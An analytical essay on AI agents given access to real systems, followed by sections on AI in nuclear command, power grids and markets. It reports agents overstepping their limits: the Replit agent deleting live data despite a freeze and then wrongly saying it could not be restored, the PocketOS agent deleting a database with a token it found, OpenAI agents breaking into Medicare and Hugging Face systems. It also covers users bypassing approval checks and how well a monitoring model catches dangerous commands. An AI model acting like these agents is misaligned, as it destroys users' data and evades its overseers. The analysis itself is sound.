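In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use outside services such as Expedia and Instacart. This was clearly useful, since the model had no information from after September 2021 and could not look anything up. OpenAI said in the announcement that its testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse information. It therefore limited its browser to fetching pages and cut its code-running tool off from the internet. But one of the first plugins came from Zapier, a service that connects thousands of other applications, so users could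 give the model much wider access than OpenAI's own tools did. In OpenAI's defence, developers could already connect its models to other software with a little programming. Plugins made this easier, so more links were made, by people who knew less about what they were connecting.

Coding agents removed more of the copying. A programmer who uses a chatbot has to paste in code, run what comes back and report the errors, while an agent can edit the files and run the tests itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first asked for approval before every command and every file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls these settings "purposefully conservative" but notes that they kept users from starting a large task and walking away. The company's engineers had reasons for caution. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agents' mistakes.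 One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. Another tried to restructure a database in a production system, the live software and data a business runs on.

Agents also got access to standing credentials, which are long-lived tokens stored in a file on someone's computer. Programmers used them long before agents existed, because a script that updates a website overnight can't wait for somebody to log in. An agent that can read those files can use the tokens. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had already advised designers to give every program only the privileges it needs for its job.

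Users then began to switch approval off. Claude Code has a setting that does this, with a name that begins with "dangerously", and Anthropic's engineers call it unsafe in most situations. In March 2026 the company introduced a compromise called auto mode, in which a second AI model checks risky actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. In August it made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business users of auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The effect of auto mode itself could be smaller, because engineers who choose it may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems.

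### What approval is worth

By August 2026 users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93 percent that Anthropic's engineers had reported earlier. This does not in itself show carelessness, since the rate would be correct if 97 percent of the requests were for harmless commands. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, which suggests that they read the plans but approve the commands without much attention.

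In a controlled test, Anthropic also paid a research firm to recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour the firm would measure. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Readers can calculate from the published counts how many commands were stopped by both the testers and auto mode.

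| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers also became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

These testers had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to show that its product works better than manual approval. Developers are probably more careful with their own data. Still, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the checks or turned off its approval prompts for system commands, and a quarter of sessions began with the checks bypassed.

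Auto mode also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17 percent. In the study with the testers, it let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers let through 86 percent. People like these testers would therefore be worse off with auto mode only if their agents attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands. That is a wide margin, but it could happen if people who used to supervise one agent for an hour began leaving several to work all night.

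Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and users doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each action.

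People delegate more as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40 percent of the time. This may be an early form of the normalization of deviance, or sensible trust in a tool that has worked well. But their experience is weaker evidence of safety than it probably feels, since 750 sessions without a disaster are consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a disaster rate as high as one in every 250 sessions.

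Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that goes wrong slowly, but it gives little protection against a single command that does damage in seconds.

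Human involvement also falls as tasks become harder. Among requests that other companies' software sent to Claude, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Meanwhile, according to a separate Anthropic analysis, the share of projects showing signs of coding agents on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

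Some companies now set the level of approval for all their staff. Garner Health made auto mode the default for its 550 employees. Gusto adopted it because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. Anthropic chose both customers as success stories, but Gusto's reason fits the usage figures.

### The Replit database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where people describe the software they want and an agent writes it. The agent could reach the app's live data while it was still changing the code, because Replit used one database for both development and the live app. Lemkin had not chosen this arrangement, and SaaStr admits its team never thought the development and live databases would be "the same single database".

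Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and got it back. SaaStr calls this answer deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so a lack of information may explain the wrong answer.

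Fortune (2025) quotes the agent's apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part". Models produce text like this when asked to explain their actions, and it is poor evidence of why the agent ran the commands.

The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and nothing in Replit's software prevented the agent from changing the database. Lemkin's protection was something like the young sentry at the NATO base, when he needed a lock on the bomb. Replit had built a reckless link, and Lemkin used it without knowing it was there. Software firms had long kept test data apart from live data, and Replit was clearly able to do the same, because its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced automatic separation within 72 hours.

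Replit also made it easier to restore lost data and announced a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. According to its documentation, Replit still keeps production and development databases separate. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one customer accepts the reasons for the separation but finds it "honestly a little annoying" and asks how to go back. Others reply with ways to do it.

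### Nine seconds at PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working on a test copy of the system when it hit a credential mismatch. It found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but Railway, the company that hosted its data, accepted it for any command, including deletion. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume in nine seconds, apparently assuming that this would affect only the test copy. The volume held the live database and its backups.

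On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, while Crane helped his customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full. Crane wrote his post before then, so it reads as if the data had gone for good.

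Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane about most of the events but not about the tokens. Crane says customers could not limit what a token was allowed to do. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, though he admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Each may be partly right, because the narrower tokens he describes limit which projects a program can reach. A token for the right project might still have let the agent delete that project's data.

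A delay would have been a simpler safeguard, and Railway already had one. Customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to change their minds, but when a program sent the same command, the deletion was immediate. Railway now applies the delay to both.

Four companies each controlled a different part of the link. Anthropic trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6. The maker of Cursor, the coding tool through which PocketOS was using the model, decided which commands needed approval. Railway decided what a token could do. PocketOS decided where to keep the token, and The Daily WTF, a blog about bad programming, criticises it for storing one in its code. Any of the four could have prevented the deletion, and each could hope that one of the others would. Some press reports confused the companies. For example, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) wrongly states that Anthropic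 operates Cursor.

The general danger was known. Anthropic's engineers write that agents sometimes use a credential they happen to find or mistake a shared resource for a test one. They had documented this kind of overeager behaviour in the safety report on Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using.

### The Swedish series that no agent deleted

*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the Swedish broadcaster TV4 investigated the loss of a finished season of its reality show *The Challenge Sverige* and found that no AI was involved. The newspaper Aftonbladet had reported in October 2026 that an AI agent deleted the season weeks before its premiere. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the newspaper's sources said the production company, Mastiff, had let an agent into its server. Before investigating,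 TV4 denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed a human mistake and a failed backup.

The finding is TV4's own, but the original claim rests on unnamed sources, so the case does not belong in a count of agent accidents. Mastiff still has the raw footage but must edit the season again, which delays the premiere to 2027. Elish found that human operators often take the blame for a machine's failures. Now that people expect agents to delete things, they can also blame agents for failures the agents did not cause, and a tally based on first reports will count some of these.

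### Links that nobody designed

Replit built the link that failed in 2025. At PocketOS, the agent made the link itself, using a token that someone had left accessible. In two other cases in 2026, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of organisations that had not given them access.

The first was in June. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that an agent working on a health research task gained access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in September, he said the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports.

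Officials were angrier about the slow disclosure than about the direct harm. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes them as furious that OpenAI had taken months to tell them. The government in Canberra had delays of its own, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traced using emails and text messages.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, followed in July. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, then reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the attack became public, OpenAI announced that its models had carried it out, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI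 model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation.

In August OpenAI published a technical report, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company.

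Pinker's advice about the Doomsday Computer, "Don't build one", is hard to apply to these cases because nobody decided to connect a research agent to Medicare. People decided to give a capable agent general-purpose tools and a route to other systems. That decision is reckless in the same sense as building a link if the designers could have foreseen that the agent would make some dangerous connection, even if they couldn't have named the system, and if tighter limits would still have let it do its work. An agent's owner can't predict every action but can check which networks and credentials the agent can use.

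Anthropic has described a near miss inside the company in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing records and tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the attempt. In another case, an agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips.

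### Cheap, made by users, and rarely licensed

Most of the older links were expensive, few organisations could build them, and some, such as MCAS, had to go through certification. But a programmer can connect an AI agent to a company's live database in a morning, and in most businesses no regulator has to approve it.

So many people can now connect AI agents to working systems that some would create dangerous links even if their judgement were very good. Anthropic drew its figures on coding agents from about 235,000 people, who are only some of the users of one product. If each of them had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving an agent dangerous access in a given year, 23 or 24 would be expected to do it. Most would be connecting something like a car rental database, which is not a high-consequence system, but people who run more dangerous systems can use the same tools and form the same habits.

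Competition pushes companies to give agents more access, though less strongly than it pushes trading firms to be faster. By Anthropic's figures, a software team that keeps approving commands by hand gives up at most about a fifth of its potential output. A cautious company can survive that loss, at least while its rivals' gains stay that small.

The companies that supply agents and host data can change the risk for all their customers at once, which no single user can do. Replit did this when it separated its databases, and Railway did it when it delayed deletions. Stock exchanges have a similar power, since they can slow every trader down. But customers on Replit's forum were soon looking for a way around the safeguard.

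### Why most access has done little harm

Most agents do routine work that people can check or undo. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions that agents took through other companies' software. About 80 percent appeared to have some safeguard and 73 percent some human involvement, while only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible. Claude classified the actions and could not always tell real ones from simulated ones. If the 0.8 percent figure is right, the sample still contained about 8,000 irreversible actions, although Anthropic's typical example is an email to a customer.

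The worst reported losses were also temporary. SaaStr and PocketOS both recovered their data, and their suppliers changed the faulty designs within days. The accidents were small, the victims complained in public, and companies with reputations to protect responded, which is how Pinker expects technology to become safe. Auto mode may be another example, because Anthropic used its log of agents' mistakes to decide what the second model should block.

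But the lessons did not spread widely. Nine months after Replit's agent deleted live data during development work, an agent at PocketOS did the same through a different supplier, Railway, whose website already had the safeguard that its programming interface lacked. Recovery also depended partly on luck. Lemkin got his data back because he ignored what the agent told him, and Crane went more than 30 hours without knowing whether Railway could restore anything. Backups and delays protect only against deletion. They could not have helped the Australian government, because nobody can undo an agent's reading of a confidential file.

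## AI in nuclear command, power grids and markets

Companies have repaired most of the damage their AI agents have done so far, but nobody could repair a nuclear war, and a large blackout or market crash would be only partly reversible. AI already advises power grid operators and market traders, and it also trades on its own. Governments keep most uses of AI in nuclear command secret, but as far as outsiders can tell, letting AI launch missiles is only a proposal.

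### Singer's case that no one will delegate a launch

In AI Frontiers, P. W. Singer responds to research such as a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. He thinks such studies assume a situation no government would create.

Singer's main argument is political. Leaders are usually confident in their own judgement, and he thinks they would not give a machine the most important decision of their lives. A democratic leader who proposed it would probably lose office quickly. Authoritarian leaders guard such decisions even more closely. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorise a nuclear launch.

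Singer also sees little military need for AI in nuclear decisions. Armed forces want AI for fast campaigns against many moving targets, such as the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. Developers also have no data from nuclear wars to train a model on, and an enemy could try to fool it with false inputs.

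The historical record partly supports this. Soviet leaders rejected the fully automatic version of Perimeter, and there is no public record of an American president giving a machine the authority to launch. Presidents have not always kept the decision for themselves, though. Eisenhower authorised senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, and the arrangement continued under Kennedy and Johnson. Soviet officials also considered automatic launch in the 1980s, after competent engineers had designed a system for it. That counts against Singer's other claim, that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping could easily agree to keep AI out of the decision because they would never have considered anything else.

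Fear of voters does little to prevent changes that are secret or gradual. The Soviet Perimeter system was secret, and launch on warning developed over about twenty years without a president having to defend any step in public. Nuclear forces may also face pressure to save time or staff. The US Air Force accepted real codes on its Minuteman missiles largely because they allowed it to employ fewer crews.

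Singer thinks AI is making war more likely by fuelling an arms race, causing miscalculation and shortening the time leaders have to decide. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI to help steer around sensors and defences, could cut that time from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. Singer concludes that governments should limit these weapons, while two American strategists concluded from the same problem that the United States should automate its response.

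### An American "dead hand"

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin feared that new Russian and Chinese missiles would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and order it. In their August 2019 War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, they proposed an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that could direct American nuclear forces quickly enough.

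Singer's point is weaker if the response is "predetermined", because a president who would never let a machine choose whether to fight a nuclear war might still accept one that carried out a choice made in peacetime. Perimeter also relied on permission given in advance. But the machine would still have to judge whether an attack was under way, and if it wrongly detected one, it would start a war. The worry about short warning also suggests that it would have to act before the first explosion, so it would lack one of Perimeter's best protections against false alarms.

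The proposal had little official support. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and was keen to use AI elsewhere, said a few weeks later that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. Lowther and McGiffin's article seems to contradict this, unless a "serious" proposal is one made by someone with the power to build the system.

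Missile submarines remain the obvious alternative, but Lin warns that AI combined with better sensors could make the submarines easier to find. That would strengthen the argument for a fast or automatic launch even if no one connected AI to nuclear command.

### What governments have promised

The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2025, consists of a "sense of Congress" and a statement of policy that AI should not compromise certain safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section contains no ban or penalty, though Singer lists it among the laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions.

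Congress also wrote that AI could improve planning and strengthen the security of early warning networks. Protecting a network from hackers is different from judging whether its sensors have detected an attack. But Encode, a campaign group that helped draft the section, describes the policy as allowing AI in early warning itself in its statement *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*.

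In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 that would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses in military AI, which could supply some of the early warnings that Pinker's account of safety depends on.

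The committee did not include the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate Senate bill, *S. 4656* (2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

International promises are even looser. In November 2024 Biden and Xi stressed that humans, rather than AI, need to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

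Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen that November. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved". This covers more than nuclear weapons, but involvement is a lower standard than control, since even the officer who accidentally caused a Patriot launch in 2003 was involved in it. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

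Lin doubts that states could verify any such agreement. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show what software a command centre is running, and a government could disguise its code from inspectors. If Singer is right that leaders do not want AI to launch weapons, they will keep the agreement even without verification. Otherwise, neither side is likely to discover that the other has broken it.

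### How advice can narrow the choice

Automation can leave a leader with the launch decision but little real choice. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that runs from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader is the human in the loop, but has no information except what the AI supplies. Planning software could narrow the choice further by selecting which responses to show. A president who saw a 98 percent probability of attack and three ways to retaliate would be free to refuse all three, but would have few grounds for doing so.

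Official commitments to human control of nuclear weapons differ in scope. The Biden administration promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, which could include assessing a warning. Biden's 2024 statement with Xi covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lin notes that it is still unclear how far "the loop" extends.

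He argues that an AI combining all the sensor data in November 1979 would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack for a real one. That depends on which data the AI received. Officers dismissed the alarm partly because direct reports from the sensors showed no launches. An AI given only the contaminated data would probably have made the mistake, but one that also received the direct reports might have detected the conflict. Anyone who builds such a system should therefore leave people a way to check the sensors directly.

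Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI might also prevent mistakes by giving leaders more time. The earlier estimate for launch on warning allowed six minutes to assess a warning and seven to launch, which left a president about 12 of the 25 available minutes to decide. An AI that assessed the warning instantly would raise this to 18. If faster weapons cut the warning to nine minutes, instant assessment would leave only two minutes to decide. Without AI there would be no time to decide, and planners might have to give up launching on warning. Faster assessment could therefore keep a dangerous policy in use when it would otherwise be impossible.

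Messmer also worries that AI has very little data from nuclear crises to learn from. A warning model trained on decades of peacetime records would learn to treat alarms as false, which is reasonable until a crisis makes a real attack much more likely. Designers could correct for this by telling the model how tense the situation is, but someone would have to judge that, and if they overstated the tension, the model could mistake an ordinary sensor fault for an attack.

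Lin does not want to keep AI out of nuclear forces altogether. He proposes five principles:

1. Humans should have meaningful control over nuclear decisions.
2. Governments should judge AI together with the rest of their nuclear posture, such as whether they keep missiles in vulnerable silos.
3. They should not rely on international limits that nobody can verify.
4. They can reduce the risks from their own AI through self-restraint.
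5. They can use AI to strengthen human control.

For the fourth principle, Lin gives six signs that a use of AI is safer: mistakes do little harm, businesses already do something similar, people have time to review the output, they can check it against the facts, the system works without the AI, and there is a way to limit the harm if the AI fails. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets nearly all of them. Judging whether an attack is under way meets few, since the stakes are enormous and the first explosion may be the only conclusive check. His examples of the fifth principle include software that recognises authorised staff by the way they walk, which, like Kennedy's locks, would make weapons harder to reach without permission.

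In nuclear command, time pressure and rivalry encourage automation, which has historically advanced in small steps. The main barriers to an automatic launch are leaders' wish to make the decision themselves and the chain of people who must pass on and carry out the order. Neither barrier does much to stop AI from influencing what those people believe.

### Power grids

Much of the AI in grid control rooms forecasts conditions or helps staff with paperwork. Britain's system operator uses forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a nonprofit that predicts solar output over the next few hours by applying machine learning to satellite images. In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator would test Genie, a generative AI tool for analysing reports of equipment outages. Engineers had been searching the reports for keywords, reading the notes and entering each outage into software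 that calculated its effect on the grid.

A mistake by such a tool could leave operators unaware that a line is out of service, and they may then overload its neighbours. But the mistake would affect the grid only if an operator failed to catch it. The French grid company RTE has tested more ambitious systems in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The competing programs reroute power around overloaded lines, but only on simulated grids.

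AI acts automatically in some peripheral parts of the power grid. Tesla's Autobidder forecasts electricity prices and trades the output of large batteries without a person approving each bid. A bad bid mostly costs the battery's owner money. A larger worry, still mainly theoretical, is that many batteries with similar software could start charging at the same moment, as data centres in Virginia disconnected together in 2024.

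The most direct official guidance came in December 2025, when the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advised that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They wanted people to remain responsible for safety and equipment to fail safely if the AI went wrong. They preferred sending data out of a control network to giving an AI system a permanent connection into it.

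The guidance is voluntary, and it leaves owners to decide which other actions AI may take. The European Union's AI Act, which is legally binding, classes AI used as a safety component in running the electricity supply as high-risk. It requires that people be able to oversee such AI but does not ban it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these obligations, which were due to apply from August 2026.

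In the Iberian blackout, operators had 22 seconds to respond with equipment they had to connect by hand, which shows why they may want more automation. That automation need not use AI, since a controller that connects a shunt reactor when the voltage passes a set limit would be simpler and easier to test than an AI system. The stronger pressures towards AI are cost and the growing number of small devices, which no control room can follow individually.

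An automated link would most likely be built in small steps. A tool that reads outage reports could next enter them into the grid software, then suggest switching operations, and eventually carry out those operations itself. For now, operators must approve switching operations, and separate relays would still protect much of the equipment if an AI gave a bad command. But those relays could also spread an outage, as they did in the 2003 blackout.

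### Markets

Trading firms automated their orders long before modern AI, so the newer questions are whether programs that learn will behave alike and what will happen when general-purpose agents can trade. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms and reported in November 2024 that 55 percent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. These figures cover every use of AI, including fraud detection, so they are weak evidence about trading.

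In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models or data could take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also warned that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI and lacked much of the data they needed.

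A simple calculation shows why similar models matter. Suppose that each of n firms has a probability p of selling on a given day, and that ρ is the correlation between any two firms' decisions. The number of sellers then has a standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, of

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)).

If each of 100 firms has a 10 percent chance of selling, ten will sell on average, however correlated their decisions are. The standard deviation is 3 if the firms decide independently, almost 10 if the correlation between their decisions is 0.1, and 30 if they all follow the same model, because then either all of them sell or none do. A firm that looks only at its own trades would see no difference, because its own chance of selling is 10 percent in every case.

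Experiments give some reason for optimism about herding, in which traders copy one another. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic herding experiments with language models. The models relied more on their own information and less on other traders' behaviour than people did, though instructions to maximise profit could induce them to herd. But traders who give the same model the same news can still make the same trades, even if the model ignores what other traders do.

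Learning programs can also coordinate without copying anyone. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, describes a simulated market in which trading programs learned to compete less with one another. This kept profits high, although the programs could not communicate and had not been told to collude. Real markets have more participants and change faster, so the result gives regulators a reason to look for such behaviour but does not prove that it is common.

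AI agents can already trade with real money. In 2025 the broker Alpaca released software that lets a language model trade through a customer's account. That autumn the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Four lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than 60 percent. The trial was too short and small to measure skill, but it shows how easily an agent can make risky trades without anyone approving them.

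These agents spread because they are cheap, easy to connect and able to act on news that older programs could not interpret. They are far too slow for the races between trading firms, since a language model can take seconds to respond. The brokers' regulator FINRA warned in its oversight report for 2026 that agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's financial authorities for a "wait and see" approach and called for stress tests designed around AI.

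Several barriers still apply on American stock exchanges, whether a person or a machine sends the order. Brokers must check orders automatically before they reach the market, price bands block trades far from recent prices, and trading halts give buyers time to return. The brokers' checks can stop one malfunctioning agent, as they should have stopped Knight Capital, but they can't detect a hundred firms selling the same shares for the same reason, each within its own limits. In that case the market would depend on the price bands and halts, which act only once prices have started to fall.
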